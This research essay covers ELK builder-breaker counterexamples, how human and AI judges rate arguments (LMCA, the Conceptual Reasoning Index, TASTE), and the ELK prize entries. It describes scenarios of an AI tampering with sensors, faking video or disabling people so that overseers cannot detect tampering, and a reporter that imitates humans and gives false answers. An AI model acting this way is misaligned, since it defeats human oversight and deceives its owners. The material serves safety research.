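Both kinds appear in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, in which Christiano replies to several early suggestions. One was to have a second AI design an experiment that would reveal tampering, for example by guiding the owner through building an X-ray machine that shows the room is empty. Christiano's broadest objection, which threatens every version of this idea, is that there may be no such experiment. Somebody has to carry out any experiment and some instrument has to record it, and the first AI may have incapacitated the people or tampered with the instruments. The builder could insist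 on using the sensors and motors that the AI itself relies on, because sabotaging those would seem to handicap the AI too. But the AI may have built itself other tools by then, or altered the video so that it looks harmless to people but still carries the information the AI needs.

A narrower objection is that the second AI might propose an "experiment" that does some tampering of its own and then reveals it, which would produce alarming evidence even in an untouched room. The builder can respond by measuring the experiment's length. If exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than creating new tampering, then a short experiment with an alarming result means that something was already wrong. In reply, Christiano supposes that an AI that spends 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering leaves a situation that takes *N* steps to undo. A simple attempt of 200 steps then takes 10 steps to undo, and the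 builder's test works. But after 3,100 steps of tampering, undoing it takes 300 steps, which is longer than a fresh 200-step attempt, so the most thoroughly tampered room no longer looks suspicious.

(Christiano's own figures are 1,100 steps and 100 to undo, which seems slightly too early for the reversal if a fresh attempt costs 200. A judge shouldn't reject the counterexample for that, because the breaker can simply choose a larger number.)

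This defeats one way of interpreting experiments, but somebody might find a better way. The distinction matters for scoring because a breaker who rules out a whole family of proposals has done more than one who finds a flaw in a single version. The Alignment Research Center also found verdicts on whole families useful for its contest, and its *ELK prize results* arranges the main families of entries by the counterexamples that defeat them.

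A scenario doesn't defeat a training strategy if it contradicts what the players have agreed to assume. For example, a breaker could describe a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it always answers "banana". This reporter would fit any training data from earlier years perfectly. Christiano and colleagues ignore such reporters because they think ordinary regularization, meaning techniques that push training towards simpler or more general solutions, would deal with them. They also let the builder assume perfect labels and honest AI assistants. A breaker who attacks one of these assumptions may be raising a serious practical problem, but the scenario shouldn't count as a break.

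### When only the cost is wrong

A strategy can also fail because it needs too much computation. The clearest case is the counterexample to having AI assistants help people do science, which Christiano and colleagues call "gradient descent is more efficient than science". The breaker objected only to the amount of computation. This objection is easy to defend because whenever the builder asks whether people could learn some fact by some method, the breaker can say no, and the builder has to find a contradiction in those answers.

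One forum participant asked whether ARC therefore considered ELK solved if cost were no object. The respondent tentatively said no, because developers would still have limited training data and no worked-out scheme for collecting it. People might also never work out all the relevant science, even in an idealised process with unlimited time. Such a long process might also give rise to reasoning with goals of its own, which could take over. The respondent admitted that these counterexamples were rather messy and said they would welcome crisper ones.

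So when a judge rules that a strategy fails because it needs too many resources, the strategy might still fail if those resources were available. The breaker may have stopped at the first objection that was enough to defeat it.

Another participant wanted to see a strategy that ARC thought failed only because it would take too many resources. One easy example, which gives up superhuman ability, is to train the model to predict what people would predict instead of what will actually happen. The respondent knew of no easy example for systems that go beyond human ability, and guessed that finding one would put researchers most of the way to a full solution. Recording every defeat simply as "broken" would hide that kind of progress.

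People can also dispute verdicts about cost. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* required new entries to deal with any counterexample ARC had already posted in the comments, so it mattered whether an old counterexample covered a new idea. One participant sent ARC two rough "stub" proposals, was told that existing counterexamples covered them, and asked publicly why.

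The first stub would reward the predictor for using concepts that people recognise. The network would score higher if researchers could find neurons in it corresponding to diamonds and robbers. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the ELK report, replied that this conflicts with the cost limit. The best predictor might use concepts that people can't understand, so a developer who insisted on human concepts could end up with a weaker system than a competitor's and lose out. She added that the idea might work in practice if the handicap was small and developers coordinated.

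The person she was talking to then asked why this didn't defeat every strategy, since penalties on the reporter also add to the cost of training. Mark Xu, another author, explained that ARC hopes the reporter will be much cheaper to train than the predictor. If training the reporter costs 10 per cent as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost adds only another 10 per cent of the predictor's cost. Interfering with how the predictor learns, however, could make it far less capable.

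Christiano agreed about the hard case but also objected that if training rewards neurons for looking interesting, it will produce neurons that look interesting, whether or not they do anything useful. A better definition might help, but nobody had one. If the plan relied on researchers thinking of something clever, the counterexample would be that they fail to. The two objections to the stub suggest different next steps. To answer Cotra's, the builder would have to show that human concepts needn't make a predictor worse. To answer Christiano's, the builder would need a better measure of interpretability.

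In the second stub, part of the AI has to build a miniature model, too small to be as intelligent as a person, that predicts and reports as well as possible. The hope was that a model this small would struggle to imitate a larger mind, as a human simulator must, while a direct translator would only have to compress what it already had. Cotra was unsure whether this would work. The nearest existing counterexample may be the reply to the complexity penalty, that translating a huge predictor's knowledge can be more complicated than imitating a human. But that reply applies only if there is room for a human simulator, and the miniature model may not have enough. A breaker who says the existing counterexample already covers this proposal should have to show that it does.

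### A disputed verdict

The dispute over a strategy called "Predict hypothetical sensors" is about who has to prove what. The strategy tries to reveal hidden tampering by predicting what many other sensors would have shown. During training, the builder installs randomly chosen sensors and trains a model, Predict+, to predict a sensor's reading from its description. The owner can later describe a thousand sensors that nobody has installed and check their predicted readings for anything suspicious. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, suggested both the strategy and a counterexample. He recalled that coming up with both took him about an hour, after about five hours of getting to know the ELK report.

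The Alignment Research Center gave two reasons why it might fail. First, every description in the training data refers to a sensor that existed, and a capable model may learn this. If somebody then enters a description of a sensor that doesn't exist, the model might reasonably infer that something odd has happened to the dataset, and predict whatever readings an odd dataset would contain. To give the intended answer, it would have to reason about a situation it has inferred to be false, which training never required.

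The second reason is that even perfect readings might not help. The AI could secretly build tiny machines that replace everything in the room with imitations. If somebody broke an egg, the machines would produce the cracking sound and make a yolk. Less exotically, the AI could look for sensors and tamper with any it found. If the hypothetical sensor had existed, the AI would have tampered with it too, so the correct prediction might even be the tampered reading.

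A contestant who had just won an early prize disagreed with both. To avoid imaginary sensors, the contestant suggested that another AI write step-by-step instructions for building each sensor. The predictor would then treat following these instructions as part of the situation, and would no longer have to explain a description with no sensor behind it. Developers could test the designs beforehand in many known situations. The contestant also thought AI could help people cover all the possible kinds of sensor, because they vary in only a few ways, such as wavelength, scale and density.

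The contestant argued that some tiny sensor ought to detect the tiny machines before they were all active. The owner could also ask about interventions, such as what the camera would show if a bystander walked into the room. Another AI would choose the most alarming combination of sensors and explain it in under five pages, so that a committee could check that the AI wasn't just frightening people. If the breaker still thought some tampering could escape every small combination of futuristic sensors, the contestant wanted a specific example.

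The instructions seem to answer the worry about imaginary sensors, at least in its original form, but they make the worry about tampering harder to avoid. If the predicted situation now includes somebody building a sensor, it also includes whatever the AI does about that sensor. Testing a design in known situations is weak evidence of how it performs against a capable opponent. The demand for a specific example also conflicts with a rule in Christiano's post, which requires the builder to show that a concern is impossible. The contestant could not think of a way for the machines to stay hidden, but that does not show that none exists.

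The strategy still fails under ARC's rules, though the contestant repaired part of it. The contestant might well have won if the rules had required the breaker to describe the undetectable machines in detail. The two sides agreed on most of the facts, so a judge who hasn't been told which rule applies could rule for either side.

### Demski's cooperative version

ARC's rule suits ARC's purpose, but the game can be played differently. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski treats it as cooperative. (Deconfusion means clarifying concepts that a field uses vaguely.) Both players want a plan that will avoid catastrophe. The breaker is mainly responsible for keeping them from accepting a bad plan, and the builder for keeping them from dismissing a good one.

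Demski gives the breaker two jobs. One is to show that an assumption is implausible by describing a plausible case in which it is false. The other is to find holes in the argument, meaning cases that satisfy all the builder's assumptions and still end badly. The builder can fill a hole with a more detailed argument or by stating another assumption. The judge has to assess how likely the case is in the first kind of attack, but mainly has to check the logic in the second.

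A helpful breaker tries to find the counterexample that rules out as many similar plans as possible. Plans and objections start out informal and become more formal as the game goes on. Demski therefore finds a fiddly technical objection to an informal plan encouraging, since a breaker who thought the whole idea was doomed should have attacked the idea itself. If a breaker has a vague feeling that a plan is hopeless but can find only technical flaws, Demski thinks the flaws are still worth reporting, because they rule out specific proposals even if progress is slow.

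The game also works with probabilities. If the builder claims only that a plan will probably succeed, an improbable counterexample is not enough to defeat it, and the builder can explicitly assume that the counterexample won't happen. In Demski's example, the builder assumes that at least one of several coins will come up heads, and the breaker replies that they might all come up tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the plan is supposed to prevent a catastrophe, but with billions of coins it is negligible.

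The judge also has to consider similar cases that the breaker hasn't mentioned. One strategy in Christiano's post on early proposals is to make small changes to the AI's actions, in the hope that one will expose hidden tampering. He imagines an AI that first installs a device to cut off its power if it departs from its next 50,000 planned actions. Any change then stops the AI before it tampers, so there is nothing to see. Few people would expect that device, but ordinary chaotic influences could also make a plan fail after a small change, and all such cases together may be too likely to ignore.

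### Turner's objection

Alex Turner (TurnTrout), another alignment researcher, argued in a comment on the essay that the method misleads researchers. In his experience, players treat one speculative danger after another as established, until they are searching a small and contorted part of the solution space. By then they may have discarded the most promising approaches and lost touch with the real problem.

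Turner's example is an agent that first learns by imitation and then receives rewards for approaching diamonds. A breaker may object that the agent could come to care about the reward process instead of diamonds. Turner accepts that this might happen, but he conjectures that the agent won't initially have a detailed model of its own training, so early rewards could strengthen its concept of a diamond before it starts to care about reward. He wants researchers to ask which training conditions make the bad outcome likely, and to run experiments, instead of concluding that basic reinforcement learning won't work. Researchers have time to reduce uncertainty that someone deploying a system tomorrow would have to act on.

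Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument. He thinks of the game as a search through a tree of possibilities, where a counterexample lowers the estimated value of a branch and researchers can return to that branch if the others turn out worse. If the breaker identifies an assumption that an experiment can test, running the experiment is a legitimate next move. Demski admitted that he is biased against such evidence, because he doubts that researchers can learn much about far more capable systems from observing present ones.

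Turner conceded that he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, not an ideal version. He and Demski still disagreed about the diamond example. Demski thought that a large enough network might already contain a part that models the training process, so training would have to favour the wanted part over that one. Turner replied that one could make this objection to any loss function, even a hypothetical perfect one. He also thought Demski was singling out one of an enormous number of possibilities that early training could strengthen.

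Turner criticizes what people do with a verdict. A verdict such as "This strategy can fail if the agent models its training process" can be correct without being a good reason to abandon the strategy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) makes a similarly limited claim for its own counterexamples, since Christiano asserts only that the failures are possible and doesn't try to estimate their probability. A test that uses ARC's rule should likewise report its results as possible failures.

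### A checklist for judges

These cases suggest some questions for a judge to work through before upholding a counterexample.

1. Which rule applies? Under the worst-case standard, the builder has to show that the scenario is impossible. In a probabilistic round, the judge needs an estimate of how likely it is, including similar scenarios that the breaker hasn't described.
2. Does the scenario respect the problem's assumptions? If it relies on wrong labels when the players have agreed that the labels are perfect, it is out of bounds.
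3. What exactly does the owner ask, and what does the reporter answer? The judge should write both down and check that the model could work out what the question means.
4. Is the answer false on every reasonable reading? If not, the breaker may try a question about why things look as they do.
5. What does the model predict correctly that it would probably get wrong if it didn't know the hidden fact? If there is nothing, the model may not know that its answer is false.
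6. Would training accept the bad reporter? It has to do at least as well as the honest one on everything the strategy measures, including any penalties.
7. Does the scenario survive an obvious repair? If a small change to the strategy defeats it, only this version has failed. If it still works after several different repairs, the whole family may have failed.
8. Would the objection disappear if computation were free? If so, the judge should record a failure on cost, without assuming that the strategy is otherwise sound.
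9. Is the breaker relying on an earlier counterexample? Then the breaker should set out each step again for the new proposal.
10. Would the same objection defeat every possible strategy? It could still be correct, and even important, but it gives no reason to prefer another proposal to this one.

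## How well do human and AI judges agree on such verdicts?

A checklist is useful only if different judges using it reach similar verdicts. The closest evidence comes from two sets of expert ratings that researchers collected to test AI models. In one, experts rated arguments against a stated position, which is much like judging a counterexample. In the other, they compared research proposals, which is more like deciding which training strategy to work on next. The best models agree with the experts fairly well on the first task but do barely better than guessing on the second.

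### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the first dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Nobody can mark a model's answer right or wrong on a question like whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. But Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues point out in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) that people on both sides of a philosophical debate often agree about which arguments are important. They also think an argument is easier to rate in context. For example, the objection that utilitarianism breaks down when utilities are infinite is sensible in general, but nearly irrelevant to somebody who has defended utilitarianism only for finite cases.

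Each item in LMCA consists of a position text, one or more critiques (arguments against the position), and expert ratings of those critiques from 0 to 1 on seven criteria. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives the dataset's current size as 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. The dataset paper describes an earlier release with 951 rated critiques, about half of them written by models. The positions came from books, blogs, students' philosophy coursework and competitive debates, among other sources. To find hard cases, the LMCA team had models write many critiques and selected by hand from those on which its best model judges disagreed.

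Emery Cooper, a researcher who works on conceptual questions, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and her co-author Caspar Oesterheld rated the other 16. In the earlier release, Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, Oesterheld 211, and four other people 301. A short critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. Raters aren't shown where a critique came from, but they say they can often tell when a model wrote it.

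According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. There are only 2,140 ratings for 1,461 arguments, so at least 782 arguments have just one rating. For those, the "average" is one person's view, usually Cooper's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explicitly uses a single reference rater to score models on 747 critiques.

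AI safety and decision theory also made up only a small minority of the items in the early version, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the post that announced it, though the team expected that share to grow. A high score therefore mainly shows that a model agrees with these raters about arguments in general. It may show less about whether they agree on arguments concerning reporters and predictors.

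### The seven criteria, applied to a counterexample

The criteria would apply fairly directly to builder-breaker rounds, with the builder's training strategy as the position text and the breaker's counterexample as the critique.

| Criterion | What the rater judges | What it would mean for an ELK counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false | High if the breaker attacks the claim that training yields an honest reporter, low if the target is the number of cameras |
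| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks | High if a dishonest reporter fits the training data as well as an honest one, near zero if the breaker says only that training might go wrong |
| Correctness | What share of the critique's statements are true | Lower if the breaker misdescribes gradient descent, even in a side remark |
| Clarity | How precisely a reader can pin down the meaning after some effort | High if the breaker states the question and the reporter's false answer |
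| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument | High if half the entry is about the dangers of AI in general |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point | High for one bad reporter, low for several unrelated ones |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | High for a clear scenario that defeats the strategy |

Centrality and strength have fairly exact definitions. If refuting the attacked claims would reduce a believer's confidence in the position by a third, centrality is one third. Suppose a builder proposes two penalties on the reporter and thinks each has an independent 50 per cent chance of producing honesty, so the chance that at least one works is 75 per cent. Showing that the first penalty is useless would reduce that chance to 50 per cent, which is a third lower, so a counterexample to the first penalty has a centrality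 of one third. If the counterexample refutes that penalty completely, its strength is 1.

Multiplying the two gives the proportion by which the critique refutes the position, here one third. Cooper and colleagues use only this product when they score models, because raters often can't say whether a critique is a strong attack on a side issue or a weak attack on the main one. The overall rating starts from the product and then moves up or down for insight, clarity and errors. A critique rated 0.5 should either pose a significant problem that has no extremely obvious answer, or refute the position but have other serious faults.

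A critique's correctness is separate from its strength, so a false remark in a good critique, such as Christiano's slightly wrong step count for tampering, needn't weaken its main point. Appeals to authority don't make a critique stronger, so a breaker can't win by reporting that ARC has already rejected the idea.

The rubric would need an added requirement that the position text specify whether the builder claims a strategy will probably work or claims it works in every possible case. Strength measures how much a critique should change someone's mind, whereas the worst-case standard lets a very unlikely scenario defeat a strategy. A far-fetched counterexample should therefore get a low rating against the first claim and a high one against the second. If the text doesn't specify the claim, two careful raters may both follow the rubric and still disagree completely.

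### How closely the raters agreed

One position in LMCA is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The objection in one critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise is only about what somebody believes. Cooper rated this critique 0 overall, two other raters gave it 0 and 0.05, and Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Cooper gave a 1 to a better critique, which explains that the moral claim enters through the second premise. A model judging an ELK round could make the same mistake as Claude if a breaker attacked the wrong step of a flawed strategy.

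To measure such differences, Cooper and colleagues use a weighted loss. When the human rater finds the critique reasonably clear, the loss is

0.5 × |Δ overall| + 0.2 × |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 × |Δ clarity| + 0.1 × |Δ correctness| + 0.05 × |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 × |Δ single issue|,

where |Δ| is the size of the gap between the two ratings. In the Aunt Dahlia case, Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 on overall, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, and agreed on everything else, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73. When the human can't tell what a critique means (a clarity below 0.5), only the overall and clarity ratings count, half each.

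On the 209 critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's average loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, while GPT-5, then the best model, had a loss of 0.208. Two other raters had losses of 0.159 and 0.151 on the critiques they shared with Cooper, and GPT-5's losses on those two sets were 0.204 and 0.211. The three raters' ratings were therefore closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, though not by an enormous margin.

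The team also ran a closer test on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them without seeing one another's ratings, and two more rated 43 and 23. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, with instructions to change a rating only because of the arguments, not because others disagreed. The raters' average losses against the final average rating ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. This comparison somewhat favours the people, since the final average includes their own ratings and reflects a discussion that did not include the model.

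Most large disagreements arose because raters read the text differently or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs to refute something. Discussion reduced nearly all of them to a gap of 0.3 or less. Raters who disagreed about whether one critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. This supports the team's idea that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions.

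Three disagreements stayed large. One was over a critique of the position that only active interference by others can make a person unfree. The critique compared somebody born without legs with somebody whose government removes their legs at birth, and argued that neither is free to walk. Cooper gave it 0.35 overall and Oesterheld gave it 0.78, because they differed on how compelling the comparison was. In another, the raters disagreed about whether the position had already taken the objection into account. This second problem will probably come up often in ELK rounds, because a builder who says "this may be expensive" has arguably conceded that point before the breaker raises it.

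The team estimates from the agreement between experts that a model giving the best possible ratings would score only about 85 on LMCA, because the human ratings are noisy. The dataset keeps the ratings from both before and after discussion, and a builder-breaker test should do the same. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the judges reached a verdict independently or persuaded each other.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

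LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), which combines three tests into one score. The other two tests count for 20 per cent each, and neither requires judging the quality of an argument.

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent with one another. If a model gives a probability for A, and another copy of it gives a probability for "A and B", the second shouldn't be higher than the first. Models generated almost 14,000 such constraints, but only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved count towards the index. A tester could check a model judge in the same way. The probability it gives to "this counterexample defeats every strategy in the family" should never exceed the probability it gives to "this counterexample defeats the builder's version". If it does, at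 least one of the two probabilities is wrong, though passing the check doesn't show that either is right.

The third part, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory. They concern situations where somebody can reliably predict what the model will do, or where the model interacts with near copies of itself. Oesterheld wrote the vast majority, and Cooper checked all of them.

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest CRI score, 73.6 ± 2.1 (95 per cent confidence interval). Cooper and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 91, based on their estimates for the parts (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and show no sign of levelling off. The researchers loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027. DTBench is already nearly saturated, since Claude Fable 5 answers 98 per cent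 of its questions correctly.

The total also puts a lower limit on Opus 5's LMCA score. Perfect scores on the other two parts would contribute only 40 points, so the remaining 33.6 require an LMCA score of at least 56. Its ratings therefore correlate with the experts' at about 0.56 or higher, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.85.

### Choosing between research proposals

The second dataset, from *TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation; Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tests whether models can identify which of two proposals for empirical safety research experienced researchers prefer. The team began with 93 proposals that people had written for a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 generated questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. Opus 4.6 then wrote new proposals in answer to the questions. The final collection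 had 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience judged the proposals. Four of them scored each group of three from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, so agreement reached through discussion within a pair didn't count.

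Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. After discussion, agreement was 68 per cent for judgements made with strong confidence. Discussion and strong confidence both seem to matter, since agreement was 59 per cent for strong-confidence judgements before discussion and 49 per cent across all confidence levels after it. Averaging the two partners' earlier scores gave 57 per cent, so discussion apparently added something beyond averaging. But the 68 per cent figure rests on only 58 comparisons, which leaves a sampling error of about 12 points either way.

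The transcripts of the discussions help explain why the starting point was so low. In 23 per cent of disagreements, the main cause was a different expectation about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21 per cent, the researchers gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. In another 17 per cent, one of them had simply misread the proposal. (Claude Fable 5 did the sorting, so these percentages depend on a model's reading of the conversations.)

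For the final test, the team used only strong-confidence judgements made after discussion, and only pairs in which the researcher's two scores differed by at least 2 points. It also limited how often one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. One researcher supplied about 40 per cent of the preferred answers, so TASTE depends partly on an individual's taste, as LMCA does.

The team estimates that other researchers would agree with these answers 77 per cent of the time. In most pairs the two proposals answered different questions, and often no other researcher had scored both, so the team compared scores from different people. Different choices about which surplus pairs to discard would have given estimates from 70 to 82 per cent. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

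Fable 5 was the most accurate of the 19 models, at 60 per cent. Kimi K3 got 59 per cent, Opus 5 got 51, GPT-5.6 Sol got 48 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 41. Each figure has a confidence interval of roughly 10 points either way, and every model except Fable 5 was within two standard deviations of chance. Even Fable 5's result could be luck, because if all 19 models guessed independently, the best of them would reach 60 per cent between a third and half of the time. There is some other evidence that Fable 5 has real skill here. Its accuracy rose from 48 per cent at low reasoning effort to 60 at maximum effort, and from 46 to 58 when it scored the proposals one at a time.

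### Why the two results differ

Opus 5 has the highest score on the index, but its performance on TASTE is indistinguishable from guessing. The difference may come from how the two tests work, which should be checked before concluding that models can judge arguments but not research.

The metrics can be compared if both sets of ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, because a correlation can then be converted into a rate of correct choices. The chance that a model and an expert put two random items in the same order is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, or about 69 per cent for a correlation of 0.56. Opus 5 scored only 51 per cent on TASTE, even though the pairs there should be easier than random pairs because the researcher saw a large gap between the proposals.

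Cooper and colleagues also report a pairwise measure that doesn't assume normality. It counts the cases where a model prefers the worse of two critiques of the same position, giving more weight to those where the experts saw a bigger difference. GPT-5's error was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Random ratings should get half of the weighted comparisons wrong, so GPT-5 got a little over three quarters of them right. That is well above any model's main result on TASTE, even though GPT-5 is an older model.

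Errors in the answer key explain only part of the difference. Suppose every pair in TASTE has a correct answer, and that the answer key and a second researcher each independently find it with the same probability *q*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so *q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.77, which makes *q* about 0.87. A model that was right 64 per cent of the time would then appear to be right 60 per cent of the time. On these assumptions, errors in the key lower Fable 5's score by about 4 points, and most of the gap remains.

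The small sample explains more of the gap between models and humans. With 92 pairs, many of which share a proposal, TASTE can't rank the models reliably, and the human estimate is uncertain too. Four proposals appear ten times each. On the 52 pairs without any of them, Fable 5 got 62 per cent and estimated human agreement was about 70, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 8. Results also change a lot with the prompt. For the main scores, the model predicted a particular researcher's ratings. When asked for its own opinion, Opus 5 got 62 per cent instead of 51, and Kimi K3 reached 66 when its prompt included examples of the researchers' earlier ratings. The best model may therefore do somewhat better than 60 per cent, though a score chosen afterwards as the highest from several prompts is partly due to luck.

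One bias also lowers the models' scores. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answer the same question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions to judge the ideas and not how well they answered the question, but the models' written reasons relied mainly on the question in 42 per cent of these cases, compared with 5 per cent for the other pairs. Fable 5 got 31 per cent of these pairs right when it could see the question, and 69 per cent of the other 74 pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 points.

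The remaining difference probably comes from the tasks. A critique and its position text contain most of what a rater needs, but the quality of a research proposal depends partly on things nobody knows yet, such as whether the experiment will work. People also found proposals harder to judge, as researchers' unfiltered preferences about them were close to random, while the LMCA raters were already fairly close to one another before they talked. The models also seemed to use the wrong criteria. When Baig and colleagues asked five of them separately which proposal was more novel, the answers had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but for four of the models they had almost no correlation with the model's own preferences.

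The two datasets also cover different ranges of quality. LMCA contains many poor critiques (the average overall rating is just over 0.3), and a model can do well by recognising them. Opus 4.6 had filtered the proposals in TASTE several times, keeping three out of 80 for each question. This would remove many proposals that a model can tell are bad, and the remaining differences in quality would be harder for models to detect.

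The evidence favours a real difference between judging arguments and choosing research, but its size is unclear. The most direct way to measure it would be to have the same experts and models do both tasks on the same material, which neither team did. In a builder-breaker test, deciding whether a counterexample works is closer to LMCA, and deciding which of two unbroken strategies deserves more work is closer to TASTE. A tester therefore has better grounds for using a model to judge counterexamples than to choose between strategies.

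### One model writes, another rates

LMCA can also test whether a model can produce good arguments. Suppose experts have rated three critiques of a position text. Model A writes a fourth, and model B rates it using the rubric and the three earlier critiques with their ratings. Model B can see from the expert ratings how the rubric applies to this position. Cooper and colleagues say that this produces fairly accurate ratings, and they hope to add a measure of argument writing to the CRI, which currently tests only judging.

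An ELK version would be simple to set up. The position text would be a training strategy, the examples would be three counterexamples already rated by experts (ideally including at least one failure), and the breaker being tested would write a fourth. Each strategy would then need only one expert session, which could be reused for any number of later attempts.

The weak point is model B, and *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up study on LMCA, shows how it can fail. Among critiques that the human expert had rated 0.1 or lower, Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, rated 29 per cent of the model-written ones 0.9 or higher, compared with 10 per cent of the human-written ones. Fluent, confident writing may have inflated its ratings, or the LMCA team may have deliberately collected some critiques that model judges overrated.

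The researchers then trained Qwen on expert ratings, after which it gave none of these bad critiques a rating of 0.9 or higher. Across five splits of the data, training closed about half the gap in pairwise error between Qwen and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, longer training reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.053. The gains persisted when the critiques were reworded, so Qwen hadn't merely memorised phrases. It might still rely on other superficial features that survive rewording.

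Stronger judges may need less help. In a small comparison from the same study, Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned before giving a rating and 0.065 when it didn't. The untrained Qwen had an error of about 0.10 with reasoning and 0.11 without. Reasoning hadn't helped 2025 models much, and Cooper and colleagues guessed that this was because developers had trained reasoning mainly on mathematics and code.

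All these figures measure how well judges rate existing critiques. Model A's new critiques may differ from those, especially if its developers have trained it against model B and it has learned to exploit model B's weaknesses as a judge. Testers who rely on this method should therefore also have experts rate a random sample of the new critiques, without telling them which model wrote each one or how model B rated it.

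## Could the entries to the ELK prize serve as a held-out test?

The entries to the ELK prize are more useful as a starting point for writing new test items than as a held-out test. A breaker needs training strategies to attack, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) collected 197 of them in early 2022, when it offered prizes for new approaches to ELK. Its researchers judged them all, but ARC decided not to post the full set, and the prizes don't show which strategies work. ARC's counterexamples have also been online since March 2022, so a current model has probably read them.

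### The rules and the results

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the contest on 3 January 2022, about three weeks after the ELK report came out, and accepted entries until 15 February. It offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a strategy. Entrants could win without solving ELK, but the $5,000 prize required a strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that a breaker would have to add something new to the scenario to defeat it. The top prize was for a strategy that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

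The announcement lists nine features of a difficult world. An entry had to work in a world with all nine, or explain why some were impossible or contradicted each other. Several come from the rounds in the ELK report. For example, the predictor's Bayes net can be larger than the human's by any margin. The model may also be able to predict what a person will believe before it has worked out what is true. Other features concern tampering. The AI may have replaced the camera and the vault's controls with a convincing simulation, so that nothing anyone does later reveals a problem. Plans that lead to undetectable tampering may have nothing recognisable in common with those that lead to detectable tampering, so the builder can't learn about the first kind by studying the second.

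ARC judged the earliest entries separately, evaluating 30 proposals from 25 people and awarding $70,000, including $20,000 to Sam Marks (Alignment Research Center, *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 2022). By the end of the contest, it had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800.

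### Ideas that earned a mention

The Alignment Research Center sorted about 90 per cent of the entries into families and explained what was wrong with each. Two of the main families earned only honourable mentions.

The first rewards reporters whose answers vary more. This seems to favour honesty, because when two scenes look identical on camera, only the direct translator's answers can differ between them. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers vary, but they have nothing to do with what happened.

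The second family tries to detect the human simulator from its internal activity. A reporter that imitates people must contain something like a model of people, so the builder checks whether another program can easily use the reporter's internal activity to predict human behaviour. In the counterexample, training produces a scrambled human simulator, which gives the same answers but has internal activity that doesn't help any other program. ARC gave the same counterexample to two entries that would penalise a reporter if a small change could make it work with many different predictors.

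A participant in the Alignment Research Center's discussion of the results doubted that scrambling could be efficient enough. The strongest known form, indistinguishability obfuscation, is a cryptographic technique for hiding how a program works while keeping its behaviour the same. The participant cited a 2017 attempt to scramble a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true, which took 23.5 minutes and produced an 11.6-gigabyte file. ARC's respondent answered that scrambling multiplies the computation required by a constant factor, whereas the breaker can make the direct translator's computation exceed the human simulator's by any factor. The participant accepted that this was enough under the contest's rules, but still expected the scrambling to fail in practice.

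### Ideas that won prizes

The most popular prize-winning idea was to train a reporter that is useful to another AI. ARC credits 16 people or teams with proposals of this kind, more than it credits for all the other kinds of prize-winning proposal combined. Ought's imagined research assistant suggested a version of this idea.

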